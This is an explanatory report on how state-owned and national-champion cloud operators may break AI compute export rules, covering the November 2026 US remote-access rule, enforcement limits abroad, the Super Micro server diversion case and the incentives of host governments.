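# State-owned and national-champion cloud operators that break AI compute rules

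## Compute rules and how they are normally enforced

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. A compute rule legally restricts who may own, host, rent or use those chips and for what purposes, or places legal duties on those who do. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has widened the restrictions several times since. Enforcing such rules usually requires help from the host state, the country where the data center stands, because its police, courts and regulators have the authority to enter the building. That help is least certain when the operator is state-backed, meaning that the host government owns a controlling stake in it or promotes and protects it as national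 policy. Ordinarily, the operator is private and its government has no special reason to shield it.

### Chips and cloud operators

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but somebody has to make, ship and install chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) named four properties that make compute the easiest of the three to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they hold thousands of chips and draw a great deal of power. They are excludable because whoever holds the hardware can keep other people from using it. Their capacity is also quantifiable. Finally, a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, so a government with authority over one of those firms can attach conditions to much of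 the world's supply. Sastry and colleagues also listed as a drawback that controls give the people they restrict a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

Cloud operators make exclusion harder because their customers can use chips without possessing them. An operator buys or leases chips, installs them in servers, maintains them and rents them out over a network. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia, an arrangement that export lawyers call remote access. The operator decides who gets an account and how many chips the account can reach, and it keeps the contracts, invoices and usage logs. It can therefore screen users, and a US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China already requires such screening. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the importer in China must vet its own customers and users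 so that nobody on a US prohibited list uses the chips remotely.

### Where the rules come from

Most compute rules in force today are export laws of a supplier state, meaning a country whose law covers the chips because its firms design or make them. That is chiefly the United States, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, runs export controls. The host state has no say in US license requirements, which can apply long after a chip's first sale. They can apply when someone ships the chip from one foreign country to another (a "reexport") or hands it to a new user inside the same foreign country (an "in-country transfer"). As the Compute Law Blog notes, they also cover foreign-made chips that use US technology.

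A host country can also make its own chip export rules. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit for anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips through the country. Malaysian officials could then investigate violations of their own law, whether or not they agreed with US policy. Host law can also hinder enforcement of foreign rules. Since January 2021, China's Commerce Ministry has been able to forbid companies from complying with foreign laws that it considers unjustified.

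The remaining source of compute rules is agreements between states. A government that signs one has a duty to the other parties to enforce it, normally by passing a domestic law. So far, agreements involving AI compute have mostly been bilateral deals over access to chips.

Whether the authorities have failed to enforce a rule depends on whose rule the operator broke. If it broke its own country's law and the authorities do nothing, they have failed to enforce it. They may have nothing to prosecute if it broke only a foreign export rule, which their country never took on an obligation to enforce.

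Host governments have taken different positions on the US data-center rule of November 2026. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that operators there should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim narrowed this position, accepting the rule for American firms but rejecting limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Singapore's government said that it does not condone companies using the country to get around other countries' laws, but the statement, quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026), does not promise to enforce American law. China's Commerce Ministry has not accepted any of the rule and has warned of countermeasures, according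 to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### A worked example: the November 2026 rule

For years, US law had a gap for cloud computing. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). But since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or to its subsidiaries, even for delivery to a third country (Quartz, 2026). So a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a nearby data center.

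The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It came into force on November 19, 2026, and comments run until January 19, 2027. The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the sender has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides significant compute to a company headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Knowledge in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems,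 such as those of online shops and social media companies.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the US regulatory measure of chip power. In simplified form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800, so it takes about 760 chips to reach the 12,000,000 threshold, or 95 servers with the usual eight chips each. Reaching the threshold takes fewer of the newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

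This threshold is low for the largest AI projects. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, about twenty times the threshold, to train the biggest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. BIS describes the control as covering computing power sufficient for training or running advanced models, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it. TPP measures computing speed, not how long the chips are used, so a customer with 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold while a customer with 800 for a week crosses it, even though the first could do many times more computing.

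BIS has not fully settled how to count compute toward the threshold. It refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies", so an operator with ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each may not know whether to count their chips separately or together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises industry to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds capacity together.

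The rule is clearer about separate buildings. The threshold applies to a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s at one site and 400 at another. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.6 million TPP and the license requirement applies. The requirement would seem not to apply if the operator runs the two sites as separate systems.

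The rule also applies to chips after delivery. An operator might import 2,000 H100s for local banks and universities, expecting no Chinese customers, and a year later lease 800 of them to a firm with a parent company in Beijing. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the operator, the owner or someone else, needs a US license, even though no chip has moved and no American company is involved in the new contract. According to Morrison Foerster, this holds even if the party in possession of the chips had no role in the original purchase.

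Data centers that already provided such services before publication have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they wish to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". As worded, this penalty puts future chip orders at risk but does not affect chips already installed. BIS has also asserted that some earlier deployments were themselves unlawful, a claim Morrison Foerster calls significant but contestable. The 2009 and 2014 opinions would give an accused operator an obvious defense.

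A separate part of the rule requires a license for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, the movement of chips to a user or country other than the declared one. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. An American cloud company can therefore equip a site in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian competitor needs for the same chips. BIS's summary of the rule includes no such exemption from the remote-access control. But it describes that control as applying to shipments to "overseas data centers", which suggests that the control doesn't cover Chinese customers who rent chips in the United States.

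### From detection to correction

International law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. In the 1927 Lotus case, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to legislate about events abroad but barred them from exercising power on another state's territory without permission. BIS can therefore require an operator in Malaysia to get a license, but it cannot send agents to search the operator's offices without Malaysia's permission.

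Enforcement starts with detecting violations, and a supplier state can do much of this by itself, using license applications, exporters' reports, shipping records and informants. The November rule also requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to examine their customers, including any indirect ownership from China or another listed country. These sources work better for detecting diversion than remote access. An inspector can count missing servers, but inspecting 760 H100s doesn't show who has logged in to them. That evidence is in the operator's customer files. A host regulator can order every operator in the country to report this information, while a supplier state can ask for it as a condition of a license but then depends on the operator's honesty.

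American investigators looking into a suspected violation can question American exporters, subpoena records held in the United States, and ask foreign companies for voluntary interviews. To compel a witness or seize a laptop abroad, they need the host country's police and prosecutors. Singapore, for example, opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a local company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. The suspicion remains unproven, and Stan (2026) reported in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* that the inquiry was still running in mid-November.

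The host state's consent matters most for access to premises and records. BIS carries out "end-use checks", visits to foreign buyers to confirm that goods are at the location given in the paperwork, but the operator can refuse entry and the host government can block the visit. Only a court or another competent authority in the host state can order a search after a refusal. Logs are easier to obtain when the operator has an American branch that a US court can order to produce them. Otherwise investigators must send a request for legal assistance through the host's justice ministry, which may take months to respond and may refuse. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can begin restricting a company's access to US goods if the host government has blocked a check for 60 days.

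US penalties are large but can be hard to enforce abroad. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation, according to the Compute Law Blog, though US law raises it to twice the value of the transaction where that is higher. If an H100 costs $25,000, the 760 chips at the threshold cost $19 million, and the maximum penalty for one unlawful sale of them is $38 million. Willful violators can also go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can impose a civil penalty without the host country's help, but collecting it is difficult unless the company has money or business in the United States, since courts rarely enforce another country's fines. Arresting an executive requires the host country's police, unless the executive travels. BIS can also place the company on its Entity List, which bars it from receiving specified US goods without a license, and under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion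 risk trade measures.

The last step, correction, is to end the prohibited use by disconnecting the customer, returning diverted chips or removing them from service. The US has been cautious about this step. In May 2026 BIS told exporters that it would enforce the license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, which many had thought was suspended for the previous year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them. BIS can license future chips on the condition that the operator cuts off a customer, and an operator with expansion plans has good reason to agree. If it refuses, a regulator or court in the host state must order the servers switched off or seized.

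## State-backed operators and how they break the rules

Whether a host government would give such an order depends partly on its ties to the operator. A government loses some jobs and tax revenue when it shuts a private company's server hall, but it loses much more when it shuts the company that runs its ministries' computing or that it has promoted abroad as the national AI cloud. State-backed operators range from subsidiaries of government holding companies to private start-ups with well-connected founders, so it helps to test each one separately for ownership, control and protection.

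### Ownership, control and protection

An operator meets the ownership test if state bodies hold most of its voting shares, directly or through companies they own. China Telecom, which runs Tianyi Cloud, one of China's largest cloud services, meets the test because its state-owned parent holds over 60 percent of the listed company. Humain also meets it, since Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the company, which it launched in May 2025 to build data centers and AI models. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, does not meet the test because its filings list no state body with a controlling stake. Siam AI, a cloud company in Bangkok, has no publicly known government shareholder.

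G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, is harder to classify as state-owned or private. Its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, as well as Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the president, and in a monarchy the ruling family's money is hard to separate from the state's.

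The US government has also become a shareholder in technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat, and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It has no stake in Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud operator, but it is a big customer. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to a combined $9 billion.

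Control means the power to make particular decisions, such as which customers an operator accepts. A government can gain it by owning shares, appointing the managers or passing a law that compels cooperation. China's leadership picks China Telecom's top executives, and a Communist Party committee inside the company considers major decisions before the board does. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, so it meets the control test regardless of who owns its shares. By contrast, the Pentagon can cancel a contract with AWS but has no say in which other customers AWS accepts.

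Alibaba falls somewhere in between. In 2023 a fund linked to China's internet regulator took a 1 percent stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries. Small stakes of this kind usually bring a board seat and a say over content. Chinese law also requires every company to assist state intelligence work. American cloud companies have a comparable duty. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect intelligence from them about foreigners abroad. The companies can challenge an order in court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully in 2008. These powers give both governments extensive access to data but fall well short of letting them run the companies.

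The protection test is whether the government would accept harm to its own interests to shield the operator. This test matters most for enforcement and is the hardest to apply, because the government may never have faced such a dispute. Subsidies and launch ceremonies are weak evidence, since a government can promote a company and still abandon it when defending it would do the government harm. Past disputes are better evidence. When the United States extended export controls in 2025 to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, China imposed sweeping limits on rare earth exports, although Tan notes that American tariffs had also provoked the move. That suggests Beijing will accept harm to its own interests to defend Chinese companies as a class, including those it has punished at home, such as Alibaba, which Chinese regulators fined 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion)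 in 2021 for abusing its market position.

The United States does well on this test. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on large technology companies, including Amazon, and Canada dropped the tax within days. There is no comparable record for Humain and G42. Both are central to their governments' economic plans, but both run on American chips that Washington supplies on conditions. If either government shielded its company from a US complaint, the company could lose access to those chips.

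Siam AI is a national champion in the sense that the Thai state has promoted it, but there is little sign so far that the state would make sacrifices to protect it. Bangkok Post's *Siam.AI to invest B70bn to expand Thailand AI infrastructure* reports that the Board of Investment, the agency that grants tax breaks, approved a 3.2-billion-baht project of the company's, and that Siam AI describes its service as a sovereign cloud that spares Thai users from relying on foreign providers. Its chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, is a nephew of former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. Salian's *Thailand and Vietnam Embrace Sovereign AI to Drive Economic Growth* recounts that in December 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Thailand's prime minister and appeared on stage with Siam AI during the same visit to the region. The prime minister was Thaksin's daughter, but a court removed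 her from office eight months later, so any benefit from the family tie may have been short-lived. When reports of chip smuggling through Thailand appeared in May 2026, the Board of Investment did not defend any company. It announced joint checks with the customs service and threatened to revoke the incentives of any firm that misstated the origin of its exports, the Bangkok newspaper The Nation reported.

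### When a company's act counts as the state's

A government may protect a company without being legally responsible for what the company does. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in articles it finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat as binding custom their main rules on attribution, which determine whether an act counts as a state's. Three of these rules matter for cloud operators.

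Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as a ministry, an army or a court, whose conduct is the state's own. If a defense ministry runs a data center with its own staff, what they do there is an act of the state. Article 5 covers other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. If a statute lets a state cloud company license other data centers, issuing a license is an act of the state, but selling server time to a bank is ordinary business. Article 8 covers conduct that anyone, including a private company, carries out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

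None of the three includes ownership. The Commission's commentary treats a company as legally separate from its shareholders, even when the state created it and owns all of it. Otherwise Norway, which owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, would be responsible for every contract Equinor signs.

General influence is not enough under Article 8 either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for their abuses because nobody had shown that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The court applied the same standard in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. So if China Telecom rented chips to a forbidden customer to make money, China would not be responsible under Article 8. To hold China responsible, an accuser would need evidence such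 as a written order or the minutes of a meeting, which the state and the company would hold.

Attribution also has no legal effect unless the state owed an international duty. A US export license creates no such duty for Thailand or Saudi Arabia, so even a minister's order to violate the license would not by itself put the country in breach of international law. Under a treaty on compute, who gave the order would matter a great deal, unless the treaty also required each government to prevent violations by every operator on its territory.

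### Moving the chips: OBON and Siam AI

An operator can break a compute rule by diverting chips, serving a barred customer, or using chips for a forbidden purpose. The best-documented diversion case involves about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. In the indictment, prosecutors identified the buyer only as "Company-1", a firm in Southeast Asia.

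In May, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* identified Company-1 as OBON Corp. of Bangkok and named Alibaba as one of several final customers. Bloomberg cited anonymous sources familiar with the matter. US authorities have not charged or publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. OBON could not be reached.

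OBON is a computer trading company registered in 2018 with capital of 100 million baht (about $3 million), according to Thairath's *Thai Company Linked to Smuggling Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). In May 2024, in an announcement carried by APAC CIO Outlook, OBON said it would launch Siam AI Cloud by installing Nvidia H100 servers at a data center in northern Bangkok, with government bodies among the intended users. Siam AI had incorporated as a separate company four months earlier, and it later became Thailand's first official Nvidia cloud partner.

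Ratanaphon has been chief executive of both companies. OBON's announcement named him in that role, and he told Bloomberg that he left OBON when he launched Siam AI. One person familiar with the business said OBON is among several suppliers that have sold servers to Siam AI. A Bloomberg reporter who went to OBON's official address found Siam AI on the lobby directory but not OBON, though a building staff member said OBON employees worked there. Siam AI says the companies do not share an office and denies any part in the alleged smuggling. Reuters' *Thailands SiamAI denies exporting US AI servers to China* quotes its statement that it "has not engaged in the export of AI servers to China".

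Prosecutors describe the scheme in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Liaw and Chang allegedly told Company-1's executives what to order. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which named itself as the end user in its paperwork. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, servers worth at least $510 million allegedly took this route. If an eight-chip server costs $350,000, the full $2.5 billion would buy about 7,000 servers, containing about 57,000 chips.

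Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the volume. According to Bloomberg's account of the indictment, Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter ending June 2024, and that October Super Micro paused shipments and ordered an audit. Import records show that OBON's purchases fell steeply at about that time, which fits the sources' claim that OBON is Company-1. The purchases rose again in the spring of 2025, shortly before a planned US permit requirement for Thailand that the Trump administration then scrapped. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang allegedly found a "friendly" auditor and helped forge leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-center space for the servers it was buying.

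For another audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment during the visit, according to the indictment. Several days later, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force when the indictment appeared in March 2026.

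In December the Commerce Department sent an officer to inspect the servers. Before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to other boxes. During the inspection Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the officer's questions. An inspection that matches labels to a list can therefore fail even when the officer gets into the building and the host and buyer cooperate or appear to cooperate.

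Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to November 12 and reports that it requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 8, 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Prosecutors say Chang is at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

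Sun's plea establishes his own guilt, but not that Company-1 is OBON or that any server reached Alibaba. No public evidence suggests that the Thai government knew of the scheme. Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, the alleged smuggler is a private trading company that helped to create a national champion, not the champion itself. That connection could still have made its orders look legitimate, since a company that supplies a country's AI program has an obvious reason to buy thousands of servers. The suspicion now affects other Thai operators too, because Thailand is one of the five countries under the November license requirement for chip shipments.

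### Serving barred customers: INF Tech and the American clouds

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. According to PC Gamer's summary of the report, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker whose parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, a Chinese firm on a US trade blacklist. The telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison then bought 32 server racks, each holding 72 chips, from Aivres for around $100 million, once it had INF Tech as a customer.

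The governments of Qatar and Indonesia both hold stakes in Indosat, Indonesia's second-largest mobile operator. Ooredoo, a Qatari telecom group, bought 65 percent of Indosat in 2008 and merged it with the Indonesian business of Hong Kong's CK Hutchison in 2022, according to Fortune (2026). After the merger, a joint venture between Ooredoo and CK Hutchison held about 66 percent of Indosat. Ooredoo owns half of that venture, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns just over half of Ooredoo, so the Qatari state indirectly owns about 17 percent of Indosat. The Indonesian state kept roughly a tenth of the shares and one special share that lets it veto a merger or a dissolution.

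So Indosat does not meet the ownership test, and Indonesia's veto does not cover the choice of cloud customers. Indosat's claim to be a national champion rests on promotion, through its partnership with Indonesia's communications ministry in a national AI center. NVIDIA's *Indonesia on Track to Achieve Sovereign AI Goals* presents the center as part of the country's plan for sovereign AI. Nobody has shown that either government was involved in the INF Tech contract.

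Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Indosat, unlike a Chinese company, needed no license to buy the chips, and BIS did not yet restrict renting them out over a network. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that an operator might need a license if it knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An operator renting to a company that worked on finance had no such warning sign.

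The November 2026 rule changes the answer, because 2,300 Blackwell chips at about 36,000 TPP each total some 83 million TPP, roughly seven times the threshold for a license. Tan plays down the deal's size, writing that INF Tech had enough chips to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, among the best open models of late 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which are much weaker chips. Other rentals are larger. Tan cites a $1.2 billion agreement that gives Tencent, the Chinese internet company, access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider.

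American operators have also served Chinese state institutions. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 state-linked bodies seeking restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS), and all four went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, for an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens, the units in which providers bill for text, to use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to buy AWS services for its own language model because Alibaba could not supply enough computing power, but said it did not go through with the purchase.

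Most of these sums are small. Shenzhen University's budget would have paid for about 12 days on a server with eight H100s at Amazon's list price at the time, roughly $98 an hour. The exception is a tender from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China for 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. A computing center in Hefei won the contract, but Baptista and colleagues could not find out whose cloud it used, so the chips may not have belonged to an American operator. Two months after that tender, the United States put the university on the Entity List for acquiring US technology for quantum computing that could help China's military.

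AWS said that it complied with all applicable laws, and it was probably right under the law at the time. Even parties on the Entity List could rent servers. By the same tests that apply to Indosat, AWS was an operator with close ties to its government, renting chips to another government's institutions that could not lawfully import them. The use of intermediaries also shows what a real violation might look like now. An operator that contracts with a local reseller can truthfully say that it has no Chinese companies on its customer list, and an investigator would have to trace the reseller's accounts to prove that one was using the chips.

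### Forbidden purposes

Some rules restrict how chips may be used, regardless of who holds them. US export law has long required licenses for goods that the seller knows will be used for nuclear weapons, missiles or, in China and several other countries, the military. BIS can also write similar limits into any license. The US government has blacklisted Chinese supercomputing centers on these grounds. These rules are difficult for a state-backed operator to follow because its own government may order the prohibited use.

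Suppose that a state-owned cloud company holds 4,000 H100s under a US license that prohibits military use. The defense ministry orders it to set aside 2,000 of them for 30 days and trains a language model to sort intercepted messages and suggest targets. If the chips reach 40 percent of their top speed, a typical figure for a large training run, the total is:

2,000 chips × 989 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

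DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so a month is enough time for a capable model.

An inspector who visited that month would find every chip in the declared building with the right serial number. The customer is a domestic ministry and is not on any blacklist. The 250 servers draw about 2.5 megawatts, much as they would when training a weather model. The ministry's order, the training data and the machines' job records would reveal the run. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means. In this case, the ministry could also classify the records, and an employee who passed them to BIS might go to prison for revealing state secrets.

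The operator has breached its license, but it may have had no lawful way to refuse the order. The order is an act of the state under Article 4 because a ministry gave it, and the operator's compliance is attributable to the state under Article 8. But unless a treaty forbids the training run, the state has broken no international obligation. If the same ministry had rented the chips through a public university and described the work as linguistics, the operator might not have known that it was breaching its license.

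If AWS did the same run on its servers in Virginia at the Pentagon's request, it would break no US export rule, because export controls do not limit what the US government does with chips at home. Under a treaty limiting military training runs, the Pentagon would be in the same position as the ministry, and Amazon in the same position as the state cloud. Their records would also be classified, and their employees bound to secrecy.

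A purpose limit also needs a rule for models that are passed to other users. The state cloud might train a translation model for the health ministry in March, as its license allows, and the army might copy the finished model in June. The army then benefits from the computing, even though no chips were used for military work during training. Unless the license covers later uses of the model as well as the training run, the operator has complied with it.

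## Why a host government may not punish its own operator

The worry about state-backed operators rests on a short argument:

1. Stopping a breach in a data center takes the host state's help.
2. A host that owns or promotes the operator gains from the breach or loses from the penalty.
3. So the host will enforce the rule less strictly than it would against an unconnected company.

The first premise applies to chips already installed, not to future shipments, which the supplier state can block by refusing a license.

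A host government can gain from a breach through the operator's profits, computing that its army could not otherwise get, or goodwill from the customer's government. Even a host that gained nothing can lose from the penalty, for instance if its own ministries use the same servers. A minister may therefore sincerely want operators to obey the rule and still decide that this one is too important to shut down.

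### Fines that return to the state

A fine works poorly on a company that the state owns. Suppose a host government fines its cloud company $38 million. If the state owns all the shares, the treasury gains $38 million and the company loses $38 million in value, so apart from legal costs the state neither gains nor loses. If the state owns 60 percent, its shares lose $22.8 million and private investors bear the other $15.2 million, which is the state's net gain. In general, a state that owns a share *s* of the company has a net gain of (1 − *s*) × *F* from a fine *F*.

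A fine on a state-owned operator moves money from one part of the state to another, but it can still affect the people involved. A sovereign wealth fund that loses a dividend to the finance ministry may blame the manager responsible, and a manager whose bonus depends on profit will lose income whoever collects the fine. But a government that wanted the breach can make up the loss the next year with a subsidy or a contract. A fine from a foreign government hurts more because the money leaves the country.

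A domestic fine therefore lets a host look strict while giving up little. To judge whether the host has really acted, an outside government should give more weight to whether the operator disconnected the customer than to the size of the fine.

### When a host would act

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, assume that a regulator punishes a violation when tolerating it would cost the regulator more than punishing it. The same reasoning fits a host state, except that most of the cost of tolerating a breach of a foreign compute rule comes from abroad. The host acts when:

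*p* × *L* > *G* + *D*

Here *L* is what the host would lose if another country punished it or its operator, and *p* is the probability of that punishment if the host does nothing. *G* is what the host would gain from letting the breach continue, and *D* is what the host would lose by disciplining the operator.

In a hypothetical example, a state-owned cloud company rents 1,000 chips to a barred customer and earns $10 million a year in profit, so *G* is $10 million. Disciplining the company would cost the host $40 million: the lost profit plus $30 million in idle servers, legal work and disruption to ministries that share the site. If the supplier state found out and blocked the country's next big chip order, the host would lose $500 million. At a 5 percent chance of that, the expected penalty is $25 million, less than the cost of acting, so the host leaves the company alone. At 10 percent,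 the expected penalty is $50 million and the host acts. The break-even point is 8 percent.

If the operator is instead a private company with no ties to the government, the host collects $2 million in tax on the rental and would spend $6 million on an investigation, so the break-even probability falls to 1.6 percent. Ownership changes the outcome only when the probability is between 1.6 and 8 percent. The host ignores both companies below that range and punishes both above it. Some apparent protection of a state-owned company may therefore be ordinary indifference to a foreign rule.

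The calculation changes if the government itself wanted the breach. If the barred customer is the host's own army and the government values the work at $600 million, a $500 million penalty would not deter it, even if the penalty were certain.

The rule also assumes that the outside threat disappears once the host acts, but the threat may remain. If punishing the company only cuts the risk of losing the chip order from 10 percent to 4 percent, the host spends $40 million to reduce its expected loss by $30 million. A public raid could also raise the risk by confirming a breach that the supplier state had only suspected. A supplier state that wants the host's help therefore has reason to promise that countries that correct breaches will keep their chips.

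### Evidence from pollution law

No one has compared how governments punish state-backed and private operators for breaking compute rules, because there are too few cases. Environmental law has thousands of cases, since governments run power plants and waterworks that must meet the same limits as private ones.

Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities under two American laws, allowing for differences in size, past violations, local income and state. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned about 11 percent of the power plants and about 18 percent of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used data from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89 percent of them government-owned.

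Public facilities broke the rules somewhat more often. A public power plant or hospital was about 9 percent more likely than the average facility to be violating the air law and about 20 percent more likely to be classed as a "high-priority violator", a more serious status. Public water utilities committed about 14 percent more health violations and 29 percent more monitoring violations, such as missed water tests. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air study to every large facility in the federal data, including factories, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

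The results on punishment are more mixed, and they matter more here. Regulators were about as likely to take some punitive step against public violators of the air law as against private ones, but about 20 percent less likely to fine the public violators. Fines are the penalty we would expect regulators to avoid if the shared-interest argument is right. Konisky and Teodoro point out that fining a public agency penalizes the public that the regulator serves.

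Under the water law, public utilities were about 3 percentage points less likely than private ones to face formal action, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18 percent of the time if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the gap still counts because their data cover nearly every utility in the size range they studied. That argument is weak, since luck still affects which utilities break the rules and get caught in any four-year period.

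The regulators in this study mostly oversaw plants owned by other governments. Local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants, while the enforcers worked for the states or the federal Environmental Protection Agency. A fine on a city's power plant costs the city money. If regulators are lenient with another government's plants, they may be even more lenient with their own.

Konisky and Teodoro also describe how a state-owned company can get the rule changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, wanted to finish the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. It lost in court, and then Congress exempted the dam.

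The Chinese evidence comes closer to the case of a government collecting from its own firms. *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (Wang, Mamingi and colleagues, 2003) examined water pollution charges in Zhenjiang, an industrial city on the Yangtze, from 1993 to 1997. The national government set a formula for what each factory owed, but the city's environmental bureau had to collect the money and lacked the power to enforce full payment. The paper measured a factory's bargaining power by dividing what it paid by what it owed under the formula.

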